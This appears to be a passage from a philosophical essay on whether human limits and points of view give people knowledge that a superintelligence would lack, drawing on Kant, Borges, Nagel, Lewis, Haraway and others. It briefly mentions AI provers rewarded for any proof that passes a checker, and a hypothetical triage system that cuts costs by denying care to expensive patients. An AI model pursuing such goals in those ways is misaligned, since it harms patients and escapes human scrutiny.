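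Proofs too big for one person are older than AI. The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of mathematical symmetry, took many mathematicians many years and fills tens of thousands of pages. According to Quanta Magazine, no human had fully understood it. In November 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that its AI had translated the whole proof into formal code. In the process, the AI found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers. People had used the classification for decades by trusting colleagues to understand the parts they didn't. A superintelligence might hold the whole proof in mind at once and notice connections between parts that no single specialist knows. That would be an advantage in understanding, even if people could grasp every part.

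People can also find things in a machine's work that its makers did not point out. On 24 November OpenAI posted a long paper by one of its models about how quickly computers can multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Two computer scientists, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that one step of the proof was a possible breakthrough in its own right. If correct, it shows that the number of logic gates a circuit needs to tell whether a list contains any repeats must grow faster than the length of the list. Researchers had previously proved only that such numbers grow in proportion to the length. In Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), Williams called the subject a black hole for research since the early 1970s. The result still needed confirmation in early December because the Lean proof covered only part of the paper, according to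 Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. Even if the result is wrong, Zamir and Williams understood the paper well enough to see which part mattered.

### Teaching grandmasters new ideas

Researchers have also deliberately tried to teach people a machine's ideas. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere tried this with chess, using AlphaZero. The program had become far stronger than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games.

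The researchers first looked for concepts inside AlphaZero's neural network. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it also considers worse lines of play, so they searched for patterns of activity that were present in the chosen lines and absent from the worse ones. They kept only patterns that were both new and teachable. A pattern counted as new if it was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games. To test whether it was teachable, they trained a weaker version of the network on example positions and checked whether that version then chose better moves in other positions that involved the same concept.

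Four of the world's top grandmasters then each tried to solve a set of puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried a second set based on the same concepts. All four did better on the second set, by anywhere from a few percentage points to around forty.

The result is encouraging, but the experiment was very small. It had no comparison group of equally strong players who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or luck. The players also learned from examples, not from a definition of each concept. Better moves don't prove that a player understands why they are better, just as people who can ride a bicycle probably can't explain how they do it.

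The experiment shows that a stronger player can have some ideas that the best people in the field lacked but could learn in a short time. It doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's ideas are like that, because the researchers used the teachability test to exclude concepts that the weaker network couldn't learn. If there are any AlphaZero ideas that people can't learn, they are probably among those excluded.

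### What the ants couldn't ask for

Chess players and mathematicians know what they want from the machine, because people made the rules of chess and Riemann stated his own hypothesis. It is harder to picture a superintelligence whose best options don't fit any of our concepts, because we can only give examples that we can think of. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer gets around this by putting people in the position of the superintelligence. He imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and writes short fictional memoirs by those humans.

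In the first memoir, people build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, and they do both very well. Then a disease kills many of the ants, and the people don't know what to do, because the ants only ever wanted help with things that ants understand. In the second, people have more freedom and a strong desire to kill anteaters, so they breed anteaters on vast farms, release them next to the ants' colonies and spear them. The ants could not have ruled this out beforehand because they have no concept of a farm, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

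Other memoirs describe attempts to keep the people's knowledge while avoiding the farms. In one, people may study the world but can only give the ants information. They can tell the ants where food is, but can't explain a deadly fungus. In another, people may act, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They steer infected ants away from the colony but never use an antifungal drug that would have saved it. In both cases the people know what the ants need but can't provide it, because the ants' concepts are too narrow.

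In the last memoir, people try to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that people do. A council decides that they would probably like to travel in spaceships at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster, but its members disagree, and there may be no right answer. An ant that understood relativity would be so different from a real ant that its wishes might tell us little about what real ants want. The same could be true of us if a superintelligence asked what we would want if we understood things that we can't.

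All this assumes that people are to a superintelligence roughly what ants are to people. Conitzer considers the reply that language and culture, perhaps with some help from AI, could let human understanding keep growing. He finds this more plausible than the idea that our minds are already close to the best possible. But the reply removes the difficulty only if nothing important is permanently beyond us, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. He mentions quantum physics as possible evidence of a limit, since people still have little intuitive grasp of it a century after its discovery.

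Quantum physics may be an example of something people can understand without being able to picture it. Physicists can't picture what happens to an electron, but they can write down the theory, teach it to students and use it to design lasers. The philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry argue in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) that we can understand a theory even if we can't grasp it intuitively. A mind that found such a theory obvious would have an advantage over people, but a much smaller one than people have over ants.

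Lacking a concept is also very different from being unable to learn it. A villager in 1600 had never heard of bacteria, but a patient teacher could have explained in an afternoon that some illnesses spread through living things too small to see. The villager could then have asked sensible questions about wells and hand-washing. No teacher could explain this to an ant. We would be like the villager if a superintelligence could explain an idea new to us in steps we could follow, and like the ant if no such steps existed. If we failed to follow its first explanation, we still wouldn't know which we were, since the villager might not have followed the teacher's first explanation either.

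## Is a limited point of view a condition of knowing anything at all?

Several philosophers argue that nobody could know anything without a finite perspective, which means knowing the world from some position, with some concepts and assumptions, and never all at once. Conitzer's ants suffer because their concepts are so narrow, but these philosophers think it is a mistake to infer that a mind would be best off with no limits on its point of view. If they are right, people's limited point of view isn't simply a handicap, and it might even give them something a superintelligence lacks.

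### Kant's two kinds of intellect

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant argued in *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that to know an object, something must present it to the mind, and the mind must have a concept under which to think of it. In people, the senses present the object. The emergency doctor might feel a hot swelling in her patient's calf. She would have only the heat and the swelling if she lacked the concept of a clot, and she couldn't tell whether this patient had a clot from the concept alone.

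Kant thought that the mind contributes the framework of space, time, and cause and effect in which we experience everything. In his view, we therefore know things as they appear to beings like us, not as they are in themselves.

In *Critique of Judgment* §§75-77 (1790), Kant contrasts the human mind with an intuitive intellect, which needs no senses because whatever it thinks of exists. People can think about a bridge that nobody has built, because having the concept of a bridge is different from coming across one. An intuitive intellect could not think about an unbuilt bridge or wonder whether an existing one might never have been built, so possibility and necessity would mean nothing to it. Similarly, a purely rational being would always do what it ought to do, so it would not need commands.

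The two intellects also work in opposite directions. People start with general concepts and have to look at each thing to learn its details. Someone who knows what a tree is still has to look at the tree outside to find out how many leaves it has. An intuitive intellect would grasp the whole tree first and see each leaf as following from it.

We can set out Kant's argument about minds like ours as follows:

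1. A mind whose thoughts do not bring their objects into existence must receive something from those objects.
2. What it receives depends on how objects can affect it, and what it makes of this depends on its concepts.
3. So any such mind knows the world from a limited point of view.

This is a strong argument, but it applies to machines too. However powerful a diagnostic system is, it still needs a scan or a blood test. Kant places even much more powerful minds on the human side of his division. He claims that nobody could explain even a blade of grass by mechanical causes alone, and that the same is true of any finite reason like ours in quality, however far it surpasses ours in degree.

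Kant doesn't make limits a condition of all knowledge. He restricts his claim that objects reach the mind by affecting it to humans, or "in man at least". He thinks we can conceive of an intuitive intellect without contradiction, and he describes it as higher than ours, though he doesn't claim that one exists. So minds like ours need a limited point of view to know anything, but it gives them no advantage over a mind that doesn't need one.

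Kant was also too confident about which limits people can't get past. He thought it absurd to hope for a Newton who would explain a blade of grass without appealing to any purpose. In 1859 Charles Darwin explained how organisms that look designed could arise through variation and natural selection, and biologists now use chemistry to explain much of how grass grows. Some Kantians reply that biologists still can't describe a root without mentioning what it is for.

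Geometry is a clearer case. Kant thought certain laws of geometry were necessary, but modern physics overturned this belief, as The New York Review of Books notes in its review of a book on Kant, Jorge Luis Borges and the physicist Werner Heisenberg. Einstein's theory of gravity uses a curved geometry that people find very hard to picture but can calculate with. So even if every mind needs some framework, it may be able to replace the one it started with.

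### Remembering everything

William Egginton's *The Rigor of Angels* (2023) draws heavily on "Funes the Memorious", a 1942 story by Borges. After a head injury, Ireneo Funes can't forget anything. He remembers every leaf on every tree he has seen and can replay any day of his life, though this takes a whole day. He can't understand why people use one word for so many different dogs, or even why a dog seen from the side at 3:14 has the same name as the same dog seen from the front at 3:15. Borges's narrator doubts that Funes was very capable of thought, because "to think is to forget differences, generalize, make abstractions".

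In a passage that The New York Review of Books quotes, Egginton argues that even to notice that a room has become warmer, a person must compare this moment with an earlier one, so someone wholly absorbed in the present could not observe anything. He connects this with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which implies that the more precisely we know a particle's position, the less we can know about its momentum. Harvard Gazette's *The problem with knowing everything* describes a talk in which he concluded that science studies the world as it exists for beings like us.

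These points apply to any observer. The uncertainty principle limits a superintelligence as much as it limits a student, and a thermometer that logs the temperature every minute keeps earlier readings for comparison.

Funes is also a poor model of a mind with a huge memory. His trouble is that he cannot ignore details, but a mind can store details and still ignore them. A computer can store a million photographs of dogs and also run a program that labels each one "dog". People with highly superior autobiographical memory can say what they did on almost any date since childhood, and they use general words like "dog" as everyone else does.

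A better argument is that limits give a mind a reason to generalise. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, recalls the mathematician Henri Poincaré's picture of a rich madman who hires assistants to check a theorem case by case. A proof makes this checking unnecessary. For example, nobody can check every pair of odd numbers to confirm that their sum is even. But an odd number of socks can be sorted into pairs with one left over, and the left-over socks from two such piles make another pair, so the total is always even.

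A superintelligence would need proofs too, since it couldn't check infinitely many cases either. But it could check far more cases than we can. If a question concerned only the odd numbers below a million, it could check all 125 billion pairs and never look for the reason behind the result. Gamburd worries about something similar in today's AI provers, whose training rewards any proof that passes the checker, whether or not people can follow it. Engineers could change this by also rewarding short or clear proofs. A mind that wants to reuse its results also has reason to prefer short proofs, since they are easier to build on.

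The mathematician Peter Sarnak has proposed a test of whether machines can do without general ideas. According to Gamburd, Sarnak would ask a theorem-proving program with no outside data or theory to settle the Ramanujan conjecture, a claim about how fast a certain sequence of whole numbers can grow. Sarnak predicts that it will fail, as it will with most theorems whose proofs depend on theories mathematicians have built up. If he is right, machines need abstraction too, so a superintelligence would have no reason to end up like Funes.

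### Has a chess program travelled every road?

Egginton (2023), in *Why Kant Wouldn't Fear AI*, turns these ideas against the fear that machines will start making decisions for themselves. The essay, which appeared in *Time*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Choosing requires some distance between the chooser and the world, so that the chooser can consider roads not taken.
2. A program has no such distance, because its information is the same as its reality.
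3. So a program follows instructions and doesn't choose.

One of his illustrations is a chess program. He claims that it can't regret a move because it "has already explored all available options".

Chess programs come nowhere near examining every possible game. Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games of ordinary length. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. With about 30 legal moves on each turn, that covers every line of play for only seven turns, counting both players' turns, and a game often lasts 80. Deep Blue could look further ahead only by ignoring most of the possibilities.

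AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as its rival Stockfish, yet it won 155 games and lost only 6 in a match of 1,000. It was strong because it had learned which moves were worth examining, and it left nearly all possible lines of play unexplored. Language models, which Egginton also mentions, don't explore everything either. They calculate a probability for each possible next word without trying every sentence that could follow.

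A chess program can rate a position as winning and then lose, so its information can differ from the facts of the game. This counts against Egginton's claim that a program's information is the same as its reality, which he could still hold if he dropped the claim about exploring every option. The program may not experience this difference, and that seems to be what matters most to him. But he grants that nothing in Kant's philosophy rules out a machine that represents the world in code, senses it physically and experiences the difference between the two. So his argument is about programs like those of 2023, and a superintelligence might be quite unlike them. Even for those programs, his argument concerns whether they choose at all, and a program that can't regret its moves may still find better ones than we do.

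### Perspective and prejudice

Friedrich Nietzsche made a more general case in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887). In section 12 of the third essay, he warns against imagining a pure knower who has no will, feels no pain and stands outside time. He compares this knower to an eye that looks in no particular direction, which would have no view at all.

Nietzsche thought that we become more objective about a thing by looking at it from more perspectives and drawing on more of our feelings about it. He did not conclude that all perspectives are equally good. Using more perspectives favours a larger mind, since a superintelligence could read every soldier's letter and every general's orders from a war, and so consider the war from more sides than any historian has time for. But Nietzsche also thought that an intellect without feelings would be crippled, which may favour people, although nobody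 knows whether a superintelligence would have anything like feelings.

Hans-Georg Gadamer argued in *Truth and Method* (1960) that prejudices make understanding possible. By a prejudice he meant any judgement made before fully examining a subject, whether it turns out to be true or false. Suppose a woman writes in a letter of 1790 that she is "sensible of" a friend's kindness. A modern reader expects "sensible" to mean "reasonable", finds that the sentence then makes no sense, and works out that the word must mean "aware". The reader's first guess was wrong, but a reader with no expectations, not even that the letter would make sense, would have had nothing to correct.

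A language model also brings expectations to the letter from a vast amount of earlier writing, and these may already include the old meaning of "sensible". Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, nevertheless reserves the word "understanding" for people, who have a place in history and can answer for their interpretations. On this view, a model's output is only a candidate reading that people must assess. Razeghi worries that readers will treat a fluent answer as the settled meaning of a text without checking the passages behind it or asking for other readings.

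That may be a good rule for courts and schools, where somebody has to take responsibility for an interpretation, but it isn't evidence that a person would read the letter better. Razeghi sets aside whether models understand and asks how people should work with them, so the restriction on the word is an assumption that Razeghi doesn't try to prove.

### Why a learner has to assume something

In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell stated the need for prejudgements precisely, arguing that a learner without inductive bias can't reach any conclusion about cases it hasn't seen.

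Suppose a villager wants to know which mushrooms on an island are poisonous. She classifies them by whether they have a spotted cap, a ring around the stem and a smell of almonds, which makes eight possible kinds. Of the six she has tested, the three spotted kinds were poisonous and the three plain kinds were safe. She has not tested the two kinds, one spotted and one plain, that have both a ring and a smell of almonds.

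If a rule is any way of sorting all eight kinds into poisonous and safe, there are 256 possible rules. Four of them fit her tests:

| | Spotted, with ring and almond smell | Plain, with ring and almond smell |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | poisonous | poisonous |
| Rule B | poisonous | safe |
| Rule C | safe | poisonous |
| Rule D | safe | safe |

All four rules fit the six tests equally well, but each untested kind of mushroom is poisonous under two of the rules and safe under the other two. Most people would choose rule B, under which spotted mushrooms are poisonous and plain ones are safe, but only because they assume that a simple rule is more likely to be true.

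More memory and computing power would not remove the difficulty. With 20 yes-or-no features there would be 1,048,576 kinds of mushroom, and a learner that had tested all but one would still have two rules that fit its results, one for each answer about the last kind. It could choose between them only by making an assumption, as we would expect from the no-free-lunch theorem.

Machine learning also depends on assumptions. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, treats an inductive bias as a commitment about what the world is like. A neural network designed for images, for example, recognises objects well but has trouble learning how events follow one another. Felin and Holweg, in *Theory Is All You Need*, point out that engineers also choose the data and decide what counts as an error. They say these choices imply "mini-theories" of what is important, even when people describe the system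 as learning directly from data.

### Some limits, or ours?

These arguments count heavily against the idea of a superintelligence that sees the whole world exactly as it is, from no position and with no assumptions. According to The New York Review of Books, Egginton calls this imaginary standpoint "the god of very large things". But a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense is finite, has sensors in some places and not in others, and starts with some assumptions, so it has the limited point of view that knowledge may require.

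An argument that human limits are an advantage therefore needs more than the claim that some limits are necessary:

1. Every knower needs some limits and assumptions.
2. People have some limits and assumptions that a superintelligence would lack.
3. Those limits and assumptions lead to better knowledge or judgement about some things.
4. So people can know or judge those things better than a superintelligence could.

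Nietzsche, Gadamer and Mitchell support the first premise well, but the third needs separate support. Everyone who photographs a street has to stand somewhere, but a photographer on a roof can fit more of it into the picture than one in a doorway.

The first premise still matters when a person and a superintelligence disagree, because the superintelligence could have the wrong assumptions. If it assumed that a ring and a smell of almonds together always mean a mushroom is safe, it would choose rule D and might poison somebody, while the villager who trusted the simpler rule stayed well. But a mind that had studied mushrooms on a thousand other islands would usually have better grounds for its assumptions than the villager has for hers. Mitchell listed knowledge of the subject among the legitimate sources of bias.

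Felin and Holweg try to justify the third premise by pointing to people's ability to believe things before the evidence supports them, while thinkers influenced by Martin Heidegger point to the fact that people have something to lose.

### Believing ahead of the evidence

Felin and Holweg (2024) call a mismatch between a belief and the available evidence a data-belief asymmetry. They think such mismatches, which psychologists usually study as errors, are essential to new knowledge. A person whose theory goes beyond the data can work out what to look for and which experiments to run. Felin and Holweg argue that AI systems can't do this because the systems fit their beliefs to past data.

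Felin and Holweg use powered flight as their example. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly, and concluded that people couldn't either. The physicist Lord Kelvin thought flying machines were impossible. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in 1896 while trying to fly, and in 1903 an audience watched Samuel Langley's machine fail. *The New York Times* estimated that success would take one to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure. Felin and Holweg conclude that nobody who matched their beliefs to the evidence should have believed powered flight was possible.

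The example of flight doesn't prove much. Felin and Holweg admit they chose it opportunistically, and many other inventors have wasted years on perpetual motion machines. The evidence that people could fly was also better than LeConte's argument from birds suggests, since Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides and engines were getting lighter.

An inventor doesn't have to believe a project will succeed to try it, either. Suppose she thinks a year's work has a 2 per cent chance of getting a machine off the ground, and success would be worth 200 times what the year costs her. The expected value of trying is then four times the cost, so she should go ahead even though she expects to fail.

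Felin and Holweg make a stronger case when they say that people need theories to decide which data matter. LeConte thought the weight of birds was the important evidence. The Wrights thought the main unsolved problem was how to balance and steer an aircraft, so they practised with gliders. When the gliders produced too little lift, the brothers tested about 200 small wings in a home-made wind tunnel. Studying the existing records more carefully would not have given them the measurements they needed.

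Reasoning from theories gives people an advantage only if machines can't do it in the same way. Felin and Holweg say that a large language model can't generate new knowledge or solve new problems, but events have since shown that claim to be too strong. According to Gamburd, about 10,000 software agents took 88 hours to produce OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. However, their strategy drew on earlier work by people, and a mathematical proof doesn't require physical experiments like the Wright brothers' wind tunnel tests. The proof therefore doesn't show that a machine in 1900 would have backed the brothers' attempt to fly.

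Even if today's systems are too cautious about unlikely ideas, not every powerful mind has to be. A community benefits when its members hold different beliefs, because someone is then more likely to be working on the right one. The designers of a superintelligence made up of many minds could give each one a different theory to pursue.

### Does a judge need something to lose?

In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger connected the way things matter to people with their mortality. A person has only one life and can't do everything with it, so she has to decide what is worth doing. Heidegger called people's involvement in what matters to them "care".

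The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith makes a related claim about machines in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes reckoning, the kind of calculation that computers excel at, from judgement, which requires a commitment to getting the world right and taking responsibility for the results. In his view, a system without this commitment can process its data brilliantly but does not care whether the data are true of anything. He thought that no approach to AI yet proposed would lead to judgement.

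Shakeri applies Heidegger's ideas to machine learning. Put simply, the argument is:

1. To ask whether a goal is worth pursuing, a judge must care about something besides that goal.
2. Caring depends on having something at stake, and ultimately on being mortal.
3. An AI model isn't mortal. The end of a training episode is only a signal, after which the model starts again.
4. So an AI model can't question the goals that people give it.

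One of Shakeri's examples is a medical triage system that is told to cut costs and does so by denying care to expensive patients. A person with the same job might feel that something was wrong and ask whether she should be cutting costs at all.

One objection is that living things are optimisers too, since on one theory brains work by reducing the errors in their predictions. Shakeri replies that a zebra does this as part of staying alive, whereas an AI model has nothing at stake beyond the error itself. Shakeri also accepts that people often chase targets without thinking, and claims only that they can feel uneasy about it.

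The second premise is the weakest. People care about what will happen to their children after they die, and someone who could never die might still dread pain or loneliness. Bacteria die, but they don't question their goals. So mortality is not enough for caring, and it may not be necessary. A superintelligence might also have something to lose, since somebody could delete it or ruin its plans. Shakeri would probably answer that such a loss would be only a number to the machine, but this assumes that no machine could care, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

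Having something at stake can also make judgement worse. Judges step aside from cases in which they have a financial interest, and medical guidelines generally advise doctors not to treat their own families. Smith's account avoids this problem because he asks whoever is judging to care about getting the answer right, not about which answer it is. But a mind could care in that way without having a short life or a small memory.

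If care improves people's conclusions, we should be able to measure the improvement. Researchers could check whether systems that care about nothing overlook patients' interests more often than doctors do. If they did no worse than doctors, people might still have moral reasons to want a judge who cares, but accuracy would not be a reason. Shakeri offers no such test, and presents the argument as an account of what kind of thing these systems are, not as a rival to technical explanations of their failures. In the triage example, the technical explanation is that somebody gave the system a bad goal, and a clerk who followed the same instruction would have turned away the same patients.

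Shakeri concludes that humans must make any decision with irreversible consequences, because whoever decides must be able to suffer if the decision is wrong. But the person who decides is often not the one who suffers most. If an emergency doctor misses a clot, she may lose sleep or even her job, but the patient may die. If the risk of suffering qualifies someone to decide, the patient is far more qualified than the doctor.

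## Is some knowledge available only from a particular position?

If every knower needs some point of view, having one gives people no advantage over a superintelligence. They would have an advantage if their own positions gave them knowledge that a more powerful mind couldn't get from its position. Philosophers and economists have made four claims of this kind, each of which would deny a more powerful mind something different. The patient who arrived short of breath might have all four kinds of knowledge:

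| Kind of knowledge | What the patient might know | What a more powerful mind would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Who and where one is | "I am the one who may have a clot" | The thought she expresses with "I" |
| What an experience is like | How it hurts when she breathes in | The feel of the pain, however much it knew about her nerves |
| What a social position reveals | That the staff take her less seriously than they take her husband | Things that people in other positions tend to miss |
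| Local and tacit knowledge | That she spent twelve hours on a coach last week | Facts and skills that nobody has put into words |

Of these, the coach journey would help most with the diagnosis, because sitting still for hours raises the risk of a clot.

### Knowing who and where one is

The philosopher John Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that the sack was in his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to fix it only when he came to believe "I am making a mess." Replacing "I" with his name would not explain why he stopped, because if he had forgotten who he was, he could have believed that John Perry was making a mess and gone on searching.

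In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) treats a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, so learning a proposition rules out some of the worlds a person might be living in. He borrows Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, who has lost his memory and is wandering the Stanford library. Lingens can read his own biography and a full description of the library without knowing who he is or which aisle he is in. He can learn from the books what sort of world he lives in, but not where he is in it.

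Lewis then imagines two gods who know exactly which world they inhabit, and so know every true proposition about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Lewis thinks it is possible that neither knows which god he is. They could not find out by learning more true propositions about their world, because they already know them all.

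Lewis suggests that the gods may be unable to tell where they are because they see every part of their world equally well. A shepherd would know far less about the world, but she could tell at once whether she was standing next to the manna or the thunderbolts. So a limited view can give someone knowledge that an unlimited view would not.

A superintelligence would also see only part of the world, so it could usually work out where it was from what it observed, but not by reasoning alone. A program that had stored every railway timetable would still need a clock to know whether a train was leaving now. If engineers ran 1,000 exact copies of a program in different cities, each copy should assign a probability of 1 in 1,000 to being the one in Oslo until it received local information.

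Some philosophers deny that "I" raises any special problem. They compare Perry's mistake to failing to realise that the morning star and the evening star are the same planet. Torre and Weber (2019), in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, reply that objective information alone can't resolve cases like Perry's. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, still maintains that some words like "I" are essential in the sense he originally meant.

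Patrick Grim (1983), in *Some Neglected Problems of Omniscience*, used the supermarket case to argue that no being could be all-knowing. Stephan Torre (2006), in *De Se Knowledge and the Possibility of an Omniscient Being*, sets out a later version of the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. When I realise that I am making a mess, I come to know something.
2. Nobody else can know what I know then.
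3. I am not all-knowing.
4. An all-knowing being would have to know everything that anyone knows.
5. So no being is all-knowing.

If this is right, a superintelligence would lack at least one piece of knowledge for every person who ever thinks "I".

The usual reply is that an outsider can know the same fact in another way. In Torre's example, a guest at a pool party realises that his hair is on fire and jumps into the pool. Susan realises that her own hair is on fire and jumps in too. She thinks the same thing about herself as he thinks about himself, but she may know nothing about him. Sam sees the guest's burning hair and runs over to help. Only the guest can think "my hair is on fire" about the guest, simply because nobody else is the guest. Torre argues that an all-knowing being needs only the kind of knowledge that Sam has.

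John Keller (2025), in *On Omnisubjectivity*, adds that when Perry knew only that John Perry was making a mess, he was missing something because he was John Perry, while someone else who knew the same fact would be missing nothing. Buckareff, who also thinks Grim's argument fails, distinguishes what someone knows from how they know it. Grim allows that a being could know every proposition if what Perry learned wasn't a proposition, but he would not call such a being all-knowing.

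Sam's kind of knowledge is enough for accurate judgement. A guard watching the supermarket on camera would have known who was making the mess before Perry did. But the guard's knowledge couldn't make Perry stop until somebody told him, "It's you." Likewise, the doctor can diagnose her patient without thinking "I may have a clot", but that thought matters to the patient, who has to decide whether to go to hospital.

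### Knowing what an experience is like

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel pointed out that many bats perceive the world by echolocation, which is unlike any human sense. People can imagine hanging upside down all day and catching insects in their mouths, but they learn only what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat. Nagel concluded that we can fully grasp some facts only from a certain type of point of view. He thought people are often similar enough to share that point of view and know how someone else feels. A machine built very differently from us would therefore find it harder than another person would to know how someone feels.

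Frank Jackson's best-known example, from the 1980s, is Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From black-and-white books and television she has learned every physical fact, including everything about light, eyes and brains. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson argued:

1. Mary knew every physical fact before she left the room.
2. When she sees red, she learns a new fact.
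3. So some facts are not physical facts.

A superintelligence might be in Mary's position with the patient's pain. It could know what every nerve in the patient's chest was doing without knowing how the pain felt.

Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains the ability to imagine, remember and recognise red, but learns no new facts. Someone who had read everything about swimming would likewise gain an ability by learning to swim. Lewis added that precise enough brain surgery could in principle produce the same change in Mary without her ever seeing red. Michael Tye objected that someone looking at an exact shade of red knows what seeing it is like at that moment, even if they could not recognise or imagine that shade a minute later. If so, knowing what an experience is like is not the same as having those abilities.

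Daniel Dennett doubted that Mary would learn anything. He thought she would notice if someone tried to trick her with a blue banana, because she would know exactly how blue and yellow things affect her brain. He suggested that we find this hard to believe because we can't really imagine knowing every physical fact. Jackson later gave up his own argument. But even if a mind that knew every physical fact could work out what red is like, a superintelligence might know far less than that.

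In *Omnisubjectivity*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that Mary's state of mind changes, whether or not she learns a fact, and that a perfect knower would have to understand what changed. Zagzebski thinks this requires having the experience, at least in imagination. She proposes that God grasps every creature's point of view from the inside, through a perfect form of empathy.

One of her examples is a woman whose friend is mourning a mother she had a difficult relationship with. To empathise, the woman imagines her friend's mixture of grief, anger and guilt, rather than how she would feel if she lost her own mother, and she stays aware that the grief is her friend's. A perfect knower would do this completely and accurately for every conscious being, including bats.

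Even copying someone's experience might leave something out. Someone having a panic attack may believe she is dying, while anyone who copies her panic and knows it is a copy also knows they are in no danger. Zagzebski accepts that the copy is not exact in this respect.

A superintelligence could use this method only if it could have experiences. According to Zagzebski's *Divine subjectivity and intersubjectivity* (2023), only a being with subjective states of its own can completely grasp everyone else's. Nobody knows whether a machine could have such states.

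A mind without experiences could still learn a lot about them by asking. In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger described the "disability paradox". More than half of the people with serious disabilities they interviewed said their quality of life was good or excellent, although outsiders tend to assume such lives are bad. The outsiders could correct their estimates by listening, without becoming disabled themselves.

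People are also outsiders to experiences they haven't had. The patient who fears a bleed in the brain has probably never had one. A system that had studied thousands of survivors' accounts might predict better than she could how she would cope, even if it had never felt anything.

### What a social position reveals

In *Situated Knowledges* (1988), the feminist scholar Donna Haraway criticised the "god trick" of claiming to see everything from nowhere. She argued that every eye, camera and satellite shows the world in its own way. She thought a partial view could be more objective than a supposedly universal one because people who admit where they are looking from can answer for what they might have missed. She also rejected relativism, because relativists claim to see equally well from everywhere, and warned that people with little power can also be wrong.

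An instrument can have biases that its users don't notice. A fingertip oximeter, for example, shines light through a patient's finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared its readings with blood tests. When the device gave a reading of 92 to 96 per cent, the true level was below 88 per cent in 11.7 per cent of measurements from Black patients, compared with 3.6 per cent from white patients. A powerful system that relied on the device would repeat its errors.

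Nancy Hartsock, Sandra Harding and others developed a related view called standpoint theory. It says that people with less power have an advantage in understanding some things, especially how power works:

1. People with less power often have to learn how the powerful think in order to get by.
2. The powerful have less need to learn how everyone else lives.
3. So people with less power are often better placed to see how the whole arrangement works.

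The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins gave the example of Black women who worked as servants in white households. They saw their employers' private lives and also knew a community that their employers rarely saw. Most standpoint theorists say such a position isn't enough by itself, and that people gain the advantage by thinking critically about their situation, often together.

In the 1970s Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University to escape a professor's sexual advances. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she had no name for what had happened and gave her reasons as "personal". She and other women compared their experiences, and in 1975 activists at Cornell began to call it "sexual harassment". A machine that had read every benefits form filed before then would have found many people citing personal reasons, but no category for sexual harassment.

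Some writers apply similar ideas to omniscience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience*, Daniel Farmer argues that defining omniscience as knowledge of true propositions leaves out forms of knowledge that philosophers have neglected, such as what people learn through personal relationships, care and emotion.

Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* (1986) has a lot in common with Haraway's work, although it sounds like a defence of what she attacked. Nagel describes objectivity as stepping back. For example, a stick half under water looks bent. We step back by forming a new picture that includes the stick, the light and our own eyes, and explains why the stick looks that way. We can repeat this to become more objective, but Nagel doesn't think we can ever leave every point of view behind. He also thinks the most detached picture would leave out part of reality, such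 as what it is like to be a bat.

Nagel and Harding disagree mainly about how to find out what is missing from an account of the world. Nagel emphasises detachment from particular positions, while Harding recommends starting from the lives of people the account neglects. If every researcher shares an assumption, they are unlikely to discover it by checking one another's work.

A social position can help someone notice a problem first without giving them permanent sole access to the facts. Somebody had to think of comparing oximeter readings by skin colour, but once Sjoding's group had done so, anyone with the data could check the result. Similarly, once some people had described sexual harassment, others who had never faced it could understand it and measure how common it was.

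A superintelligence could read more testimony than anyone else, and it might notice that women who worked for certain men were unusually likely to resign. To learn why, it would still depend on people being willing to say.

### What nobody has written down

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that central planners can't run an economy well because the knowledge they would need is scattered among millions of people. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by finding cargo for ships that would otherwise sail half-empty. Markets use such knowledge without gathering it in one place. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of firms use less tin without having to know why.

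The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, a cyclist who starts to fall steers in the direction of the fall, and the resulting turn pushes the bicycle upright. For a given amount of lean, doubling the speed makes the necessary turn four times as wide. Good riders follow this rule without having heard of it, and Polanyi thought knowing it wouldn't teach anyone to ride.

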